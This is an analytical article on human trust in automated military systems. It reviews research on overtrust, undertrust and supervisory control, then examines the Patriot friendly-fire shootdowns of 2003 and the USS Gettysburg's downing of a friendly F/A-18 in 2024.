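# Trust calibration and feedback between human operators and autonomous military and robotic systems

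## Trust, reliance and the feedback loop between operator and machine

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do in the situation at hand. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have written about it since the 1980s, and much of the early work used simulated process plants. Armed forces have the same problem with higher stakes. A missile crew, a pilot whose aircraft can take over the controls to avoid the ground, and a soldier receiving a robot's advice about a building all have to decide, often within seconds, whether to rely on the machine or override it. They may kill people on their own side if they rely on it when it is wrong, or lose its protection if they override it when it is right.

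Some engineers want to improve these decisions by having the machine estimate the operator's state of mind and adjust what it shows or does.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definition. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to a bad one. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter, since nobody needs to trust a machine whose every step they can check, or one whose failure would have no consequences for them.

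Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance is the act of letting the machine act or following its advice. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine lead to trust, trust leads to an intention, and the intention leads to an action, though other factors intervene along the way. An operator who trusts an autopilot may not use it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust it but use it anyway because three other tasks are waiting.

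Compliance is narrower and means agreeing with a particular recommendation or alarm from the machine. A warning system also gives information when it is silent, and an operator who looks elsewhere because no alarm has sounded is relying on it without complying. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment in which 88 people combined a flight task with a signalling system, builds on the hypothesis that the two behaviours have separate sources. Under this hypothesis, false alarms affect compliance through trust in the signals, while missed events affect reliance through trust in the silences.

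In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglect of automation that would have helped. They called it abuse when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the job this leaves to the operator. Lee and See give an example of misuse from the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

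False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and they often arise because designers overlook how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose an alarm detects 99 percent of incoming missiles and goes off for only 1 percent of harmless tracks. If one track in a thousand is a missile, a thousand tracks produce about eleven alarms, of which ten are false. A crew that reasonably learns from experience to doubt this alarm will probably also doubt it when the missile is real.

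Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because no alert came, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong instruction. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. The pilots missed 55 percent of the automation failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance. When a false alert reported an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal, all 25 shut the engine down. That decision is easier to excuse than the missed failures, because a pilot may reasonably prefer losing one engine to risking a fire. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the failures.

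### Why one level of trust is not enough

Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust (here, undertrust). But a machine's capability usually varies by task. A surveillance drone might hold its course on 99 flights out of 100 but identify vehicles correctly only 70 times out of 100, so high trust is appropriate for its navigation but dangerous for its identifications. An operator who trusts the drone as a whole to be right about 85 percent of the time will waste attention checking the navigation and accept identifications she ought to question.

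This operator lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that differs between the functions of one system. Temporal specificity, also their term, means trust that follows changes in capability from moment to moment. If the drone's identification accuracy drops to 50 percent at dusk and the operator's trust stays at the level that was correct at noon, the operator now overtrusts the drone. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only a little.

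### Supervising a machine

In all these cases the operator practises supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring a process that a machine carries out, and intervening when needed. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, distinguish two arrangements. Under management by consent, the machine waits until the operator approves. Military writers often say that this operator is "in the loop". Under management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a set time, and the operator is "on the loop". If a distracted or doubtful operator does nothing, a weapon will not fire under management by consent but will fire under management by exception.

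Researchers often place such arrangements on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, which runs from fully manual to fully automatic. Cummings and colleagues write that too much automation can cause lost skills, poor situational awareness and slow recovery from failures, while too little can overload the operator. Higher levels of automation generally reduce workload in routine operation, but there is still a limit to how much one person can supervise. In an experiment on controlling Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, operators' performance and situational awareness were significantly lower with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

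A single scale also does not show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four kinds of function that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In air defence, a radar picks up a track, a computer classifies it as a missile, the system recommends an engagement, and a launcher fires. A battery could automate the first two steps fully and leave the others to its crew. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by the later steps, as a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026).

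Trust matters most when automation makes decisions or carries out actions. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that automation which gathers or analyses information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70 percent reliable, presumably because people can still weigh the information. When the machine proposes a decision, the operator can only accept or reject it. Lee and See also point to a difference in how easily operators can observe automation. An operator can watch a target-cueing display without relying on it, and so keep learning how good it is, but automation that carries out actions is hard to observe unless someone lets it act. This may be one reason trust does not fully recover once a repaired machine works properly again.

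### The loop, part by part

Trust and reliance form a loop even if nobody designs one. People who trust a machine use it, see more of its behaviour, and often come to trust it more. People who distrust it switch it off and learn nothing new. Lee and See argue that this feedback can push two operators who start with slightly different attitudes towards fully automatic and fully manual control. It also has inertia. They report that a first-order differential equation can describe how trust changes, and that such a model accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance on a laboratory system. The simplest equation of this type is

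τ · dT/dt = C − T

where T is trust, C is the trust that the machine's current performance warrants, and τ is a time constant. If performance suddenly drops and stays down, the excess trust decays exponentially. With a time constant of ten minutes (a figure chosen only for illustration), 37 percent of the excess remains after ten minutes and 14 percent after twenty.

In the engineered closed loop, the machine also adjusts to the operator. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), two of them serving US officers, argue in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* that militaries should monitor the people who work with AI as well as the AI, much as some cars use video to check that the driver is paying attention. Akash and colleagues go further and use measurements of the operator to adjust the machine's behaviour.

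Their loop starts from the operator's mental state, which nobody can observe directly. They reduce it to two variables, trust and workload, each either low or high. The machine records signs of that state, in their case whether operators agree with a recommendation and how long they take to respond. Other designs use questionnaires, gaze or heart rate.

An operator model then estimates the operator's hidden state from these signs. It needs one rule for how the state changes (for instance, how likely low trust is to become high after a correct recommendation) and another for how each state affects behaviour (how often a trusting operator agrees). Akash and colleagues fitted both rules to experimental data. Their model was a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when the decision-maker can only infer the relevant state.

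The machine can use the estimate to change the information it displays, and so its transparency, which is how well the interface lets the operator understand the machine's intent, reasoning, performance and plans. It can also change its level of autonomy, taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded and handing it back later. Or it can change its own actions, for example by attempting an easy job before a hard one. Systems that vary their autonomy or information in this way are called adaptive automation. Not all of them measure the operator. Cummings and colleagues note that a designer can tie the change to an event, such as the start of a bombing run, though a fixed rule of this kind works badly when something unexpected happens and doesn't account for differences between people.

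The last part is the objective, the quantity the controller maximises. It usually combines correct decisions and time saved. Trust itself would be a poor choice, because a controller that maximised it would encourage overtrust whenever the machine was unreliable. Workload matters because explanations take time to read, so showing everything is not always best.

In one turn of the loop, the machine might recommend heavy armour for a building search, and the operator might refuse after a long pause. The model would lower its estimate of the operator's trust and raise its estimate of their workload. The controller would then calculate whether showing more evidence with the next recommendation would improve the decision enough to justify the extra reading.

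### What the measurements capture and miss

All of this depends on how trust is measured. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology.

Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust as Lee and See define it, because people report the attitude directly. One widely used checklist has 12 items that people rate from 1 to 7. But people answer after the event, and Akash and colleagues consider repeated questioning impractical for a controller that has to work in real time. The answers may also be a poor guide to what people will do. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found quite a low average correlation across people.

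*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found the same gap in an experiment with 17 US Army aviators, who performed four simulated flight tasks at once with automation available for each. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust automation nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left it on. They also used it about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, even though using it raised their scores. The sample was small, and the trials lasted about five minutes each, which may have been too short to notice the difference in reliability, so the study is weak evidence that trust has no effect on reliance, but better evidence that designers cannot infer reliance from a questionnaire.

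These findings may be compatible with the much better fit of Lee and See's equation, which follows reliance over time. A designer could learn little about which of two pilots will use the autopilot by comparing the trust they report, but could still use a fall in one pilot's trust to predict what that pilot will do next. If so, an operator model would need to be fitted to each individual.

A machine can log an operator's behaviour without interrupting anyone, but behaviour is an ambiguous sign of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both choose to rely on a machine, one because she thinks it trustworthy and the other despite thinking it is not. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that there may be no behaviour to observe when the person and the machine do not interact. This is the normal condition of an operator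 on the loop who watches a system and vetoes nothing.

Response time is a reasonable but imperfect sign of workload. People under load tend to answer more slowly, but according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, people doing two tasks at once also usually respond faster when they trust the system and can respond more slowly when they do not. Akash and colleagues assume that trust affects only compliance and that workload affects only response time. This assumption keeps their model small enough to fit, but it probably does not hold in general. In the Army experiment, compliance rose with workload, though the comparison is loose because compliance there meant switching on the automation after a prompt, and the prompts appeared when performance was already slipping. A controller that treated every agreement as a sign of trust could mistake an overloaded operator for one who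 trusts the system.

Gaze shows what the operator is checking and how often, though not why. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* reports that gaze measures predicted trust, but people also looked back at the machine more often when the surroundings became more complex. Heart rate and skin conductance give a continuous signal, but according to Cummings and colleagues the readings are noisy and vary greatly from person to person. Ranes and colleagues left physiology out of their trust measures because they judged that it reflects arousal, and so stress more than trust.

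### When an adversary interferes

In a contested environment, an adversary jams, deceives, hacks or attacks sensors, links and navigation. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and intermittent signals among the difficulties of moving a robot from benign civilian settings to military ones. These would strain any control system, but deception is worse for trust calibration because it distorts the evidence people use to decide how much to trust the system.

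The machine's reliability can now change without warning, and trust lags behind performance even when the operator sees every failure. A jammer can make a good sensor useless in a moment. Machine learning systems are especially vulnerable. Konaev and colleagues cite an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after someone had altered pixels in ways invisible to the human eye. An operator who sees the image will catch the error, but has no reason to doubt the label "gun" if that is all the system displays.

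The operator's evidence may also be false or missing. If a drone's navigation receiver is deceived, the display can show a normal flight while the drone flies somewhere else. Long experience of good flights makes the operator more likely to trust the false display, and so may a more detailed display, even if every added detail comes from the same corrupted signal. When the link drops, the operator cannot tell whether the machine is failing or just out of contact, and can no longer veto its actions. An adversary can also try to cause disuse by setting off false alarms until the crew ignores them.

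The engineered loop inherits these problems and has some of its own. A delayed link makes the operator's answers appear slow, which the model may register as high workload. A heart rate that rises under attack is weak evidence about the operator's trust in the machine. The most serious difficulty is that the model requires data on the machine's recent performance. In the version by Akash and colleagues, one input is whether the last recommendation was reliable or faulty. An experimenter knows this, but in the field the information may arrive late, never arrive, or come from the sensor under attack. If the system records a wrong recommendation as correct, an operator who rightly refused it will appear to trust the machine too little, and the controller may try to raise that trust.

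## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: supervising an automatic weapon

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that entered service in 1984. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van from which two soldiers run engagements. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The Army's full reports on the shootdowns are secret. The public record consists mainly of official summaries and the writings of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

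### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, or management by consent, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threatening tracks, but nothing fires until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, or management by exception, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. A crew can change modes with a switch, and in both modes an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

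Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where operators could influence the engagement logic during an engagement. Citing an engineer at the main contractor, he traces this design to Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have mattered little. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where a friendly aircraft can look like a threat. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably.

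At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the system afterward, although analysts later disputed how many Scuds it had hit. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

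### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time. When the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's display showed one coming straight at the Patriot crew. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which asks an aircraft's transponder for a coded reply, went unanswered. The crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

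The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power supply failure, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before engine start and found it working. The battery could query Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado might not have answered in Mode 1, depending on how much of its equipment had failed, but the inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

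The battery also had poor communications. Its equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. Crew training, too, focused on generic threats, and it included little on recognising false alarms.

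Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and adds that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports three minutes between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. A minute might be enough to call the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds a crew can do little except accept or refuse what the display shows.

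The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was probably not firing automatically. The Ministry of Defence writes that the battery's crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. If so, operators who had the authority to refuse the engagement made an error of commission. US Central Command nevertheless found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

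### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery told the battalion's command centre that an Iraqi missile was incoming, and the centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was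 real. But both batteries used the same kind of equipment, so the second report may have added much less evidence than the operators thought.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

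There was no ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type that destroys its target by hitting it. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it gets close to its target, and this one's seeker found White's aircraft.

The standby arrangement was in effect an improvised form of management by consent. It added a human decision by using a control meant for something else, so "ready" became the command to fire but kept its old name. To use the arrangement safely, the tactical director had to remember which mode the equipment in someone else's van was in.

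The published accounts differ on important points. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley says that the director did not mean to fire. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Only his account explains how the launch happened, and his team had read the inquiry documents, but he published it 14 years after the event.

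An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a case of hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman said in December 2004 that the case warranted no disciplinary action, so it seems nobody acted on the recommendation.

### How often Patriot was wrong

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. None of the nine missiles did damage. Crews therefore had good reason to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles.

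The crews had much less reason to trust the Patriot system when it reported an anti-radiation missile than when it reported a ballistic missile. Nine of the ten launches at supposed ballistic missiles were at real ones, while the only launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile was at the Tornado. One case is weak evidence of the true error rate, but it suggests that the crews' trust needed to differ more between the system's functions.

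The Board also pointed to the low base rate of enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 Patriot units watching them, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in exercises. If the transponder had failed to reply on one sortie in a hundred, there would have been 410 friendly flights with no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles. Patriot also used speed, altitude and angle of descent to classify targets, so a missing reply alone would not have led to a launch, but it was much weaker evidence of an enemy than the crews' training implied.

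The 18 percent figure covers only tracks that a battery fired on. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a journalist with a Patriot unit whose operators saw spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real, so at least some crews had begun to doubt the display. The same report describes a US F-16 pilot firing on a Patriot battery after its radar targeted him, which the Board counts as a third friendly-fire incident.

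### Why the crews trusted it

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

They began with undisciplined automation, their name for what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Nobody had checked whether Patriot's operators could do the job that the designers left them. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach training courses or tactical procedures, so the crews had no way to calibrate their trust to account for it.

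Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged what Hawley calls naive trust. After the war, the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people, some in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" when crews needed judgment. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

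Vigilance has the most laboratory research behind it of any part of the diagnosis. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cite studies showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe a "Catch-22" in supervisory control, in which designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then keep a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

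But both crews saw the track and acted on it, so failing to notice a signal does not explain either shootdown very well. Their difficulty was judging within seconds whether the track was real, while knowing little about what else was in the air. Long hours of inactivity may have made this harder, since people who have not been controlling a process need time to work out what is going on. The public evidence doesn't show how long either crew had been on watch, so we can only guess whether fatigue or boredom contributed.

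Hawley had predicted this kind of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper and later led the team that confirmed his prediction, which is a reason for some caution about its findings. But the Defense Science Board, which had mostly different members and a wider remit, also concluded that Patriot's operation was too automatic for the conditions and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

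### "Positive human control" in practice

For about 20 years, US air defence systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control", a phrase similar to the language of current US weapons policy. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase and that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used Patriot. Officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

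By his own stricter test, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whichever mode it is in. The Tornado case supports this view. If a crew has authority to refuse but always accepts what the display shows, requiring its consent only adds a delay. Hawley and Mares therefore define effective supervisory control by who really makes the firing decision, and uncritical agreement with the machine does not count.

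### The Navy's approach to Aegis

Aegis, the air defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can also classify targets and fire at them without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot to show how two organisations can use similar technology differently. In their account, the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured human decisions.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that does not reply. By contrast, a Patriot crew in 2003 consisted of two people in a van, and the official default was automatic engagement.

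Differences between the two systems weaken the comparison. Aegis crews can separately activate automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks, and they can confine the queries to one area. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Aegis therefore seems to offer more of the leverage points that Hawley found lacking in Patriot, and design may account for some of the apparent difference in doctrine.

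The Navy's scepticism also has limits. The 1991 manual goes on to say that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew that followed this advice might well have fired on the Tornado too.

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. They present this as bias against automation, but the crew could as easily have misread a display under stress, and research they cite in a note points to the interface design. The Navy then spent more than ten years studying decision-making and, according to Hawley and Mares, concluded that good decisions depend on expert knowledge of the situation, and that crews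 must train as teams and learn to adapt when a drill doesn't fit. Even so, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly F/A-18s in 2024 and hit one, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports.

### Design, training or organisation

The fixes made after the 2003 shootdowns suggest which faults mattered. Design is the easiest to blame in the F/A-18's case. If readying the launchers had been separate from consenting to fire, the tactical director's order would have been harmless. The Army later separated the two with a feature called Weapon Safe, which lets launchers stay ready but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This would probably have saved White, the F/A-18's pilot, but it would not have saved the Tornado if, as seems likely, the Patriot crew consented to that engagement.

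The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Its reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after each take-off. Narrower missile criteria might also have prevented the engagement. A better trained Patriot crew might have waited, but waiting would have been very risky if the missile had been real, and the crew could not have known that the transponder was broken. Training seems a weaker explanation here than equipment and planning.

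The Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot, responded by barring the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There were no more friendly-fire incidents, but also no more Patriot launches. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley considers it lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

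In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. According to Hawley, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. The new equipment was therefore not enough by itself, but the test left open whether it would have worked with capable crews, because the unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance.

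Training has since improved somewhat. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. His team had demonstrated a training method built on deliberate practice with expert instructors. Units were able to get the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

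The evidence against the organisation seems strongest. The Army had test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks, yet it made automatic engagement the default, shortened training and moved experienced people out of the crews. With better decisions, it could have corrected the design or prepared operators for its failures. However, "organisation" is a broad category, and almost any fault in equipment or training counts as organisational if one traces its causes back far enough.

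Hawley doubts that even a much better organisation could make supervision reliable. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who oversees a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect reliable human control of such a system. Yet he does not want the Army to give up automatic mode. In a mass ballistic missile attack, operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and their lack of trust would then be as dangerous as excessive trust was in 2003.

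## USS Gettysburg, 2024: deciding with failing identification systems

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it.

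Gettysburg's Aegis system showed the jets only as "unknown", whereas the Patriot crews' displays in 2003 had wrongly shown incoming missiles. The crew of Gettysburg took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, partly because nothing on the screen marked them as friendly. The equipment that should have marked them had been failing for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it.

### The night in sequence

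The Truman's strike group entered the Red Sea on 14 December to defend shipping against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg joined it four days later as air defence commander, in charge of the group's defensive missiles. A different commander, on the carrier, controlled the fighters. On the evening of 21 December the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

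The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer who used the investigation as his main source, gives most of the times below. Air Force Times reported the return of Link 16, a military datalink. The original times are in UTC (Zulu time). Local time was three hours ahead, so the Navy dates the shootdown to 22 December.

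| UTC | Local time | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16:49–17:11 | 19:49–20:11 | Defensive fighters and an E-2D radar aircraft take off |
| 18:15 | 21:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16 |
| 18:17 | 21:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 18:21 | 21:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | 23:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
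| Just after 21:00 | Just after 00:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:09 | 00:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile |
| 21:51 | 00:51 | The last strike aircraft has landed |
| 23:23 | 02:23 | Gettysburg detects two tracks coming towards it |
| 23:24–23:25 | 02:24–02:25 | Gettysburg announces an engagement by radio and fires its first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | | Gettysburg fires its second missile |

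Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC, which fits if the first missile was launched shortly after the radio call. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the first crew watched the missile approach "shortly before 2 a.m. local time". That local time is probably imprecise, since 23:25 UTC is 25 minutes past the hour in every whole-hour time zone.

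The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. It was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and its crew had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and switched off the jet's electronic warfare equipment for landing. They saw the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone, until it turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its pilot accelerated and manoeuvred, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

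A helicopter was approaching Gettysburg's deck at the time, and nobody had warned its crew. The flash of the first launch overloaded their night vision goggles, and the cruiser fired again while they were still nearby.

### What the crew could see

A warship can recognise a friendly aircraft in several ways, and on Gettysburg nearly all of them had deteriorated.

The IFF equipment used Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode than the Mode 4 that failed on the Tornado in 2003. Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. The equipment also failed five times in the last five hours, and the crew reset it each time. Investigators quoted by TWZ described several intermittent faults. Sometimes the screen showed stale IFF data or failed to show Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the IFF data did not match the tracks on the network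 through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements. Faults like these are hard to notice because old replies can look much like new ones, and an aircraft whose reply never reaches the screen looks the same as one that did not reply.

Friendly aircraft also report their position and identity over Link 16. The link was down for three hours but returned more than two hours before the shootdown, so the outage cannot fully explain the mistake. But investigators listed a problem with these position reports among the ship's deficiencies and blamed the error partly on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The link's return may have encouraged that belief.

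The radar picture was poor too. To let its helicopter land, the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar on the E-2D overhead had a fault. The two jets seem to have appeared on Gettysburg's screens as new tracks only a minute or two before the first launch, giving the crew little time to work out what they were by following them.

The crew could have compared the tracks with the flight plan, but they did not know the plan well. According to Shukla, they had a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships were to hand over targets. During the night, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. Later some radio messages went unacknowledged,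 and people on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, although two patrols of defensive fighters, their tankers and the E-2D were still in the air.

More practice together might have exposed some of these gaps. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, before the deployment, a shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

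Business Insider reports that the investigators raised fatigue as a possible contributing factor. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes them on "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the watch team's understanding. It is hard to give fatigue much weight without figures for sleep or hours on duty.

### The fault and the failure to report it

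Gettysburg's crew could not have prevented the IFF fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the Navy had found the same interoperability problem "across the board" in its surface fleet, and that the problem needed a software fix.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction and the E-2D's radar fault among the causes. The investigators cited the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 in explaining why the decision to fire was wrong.

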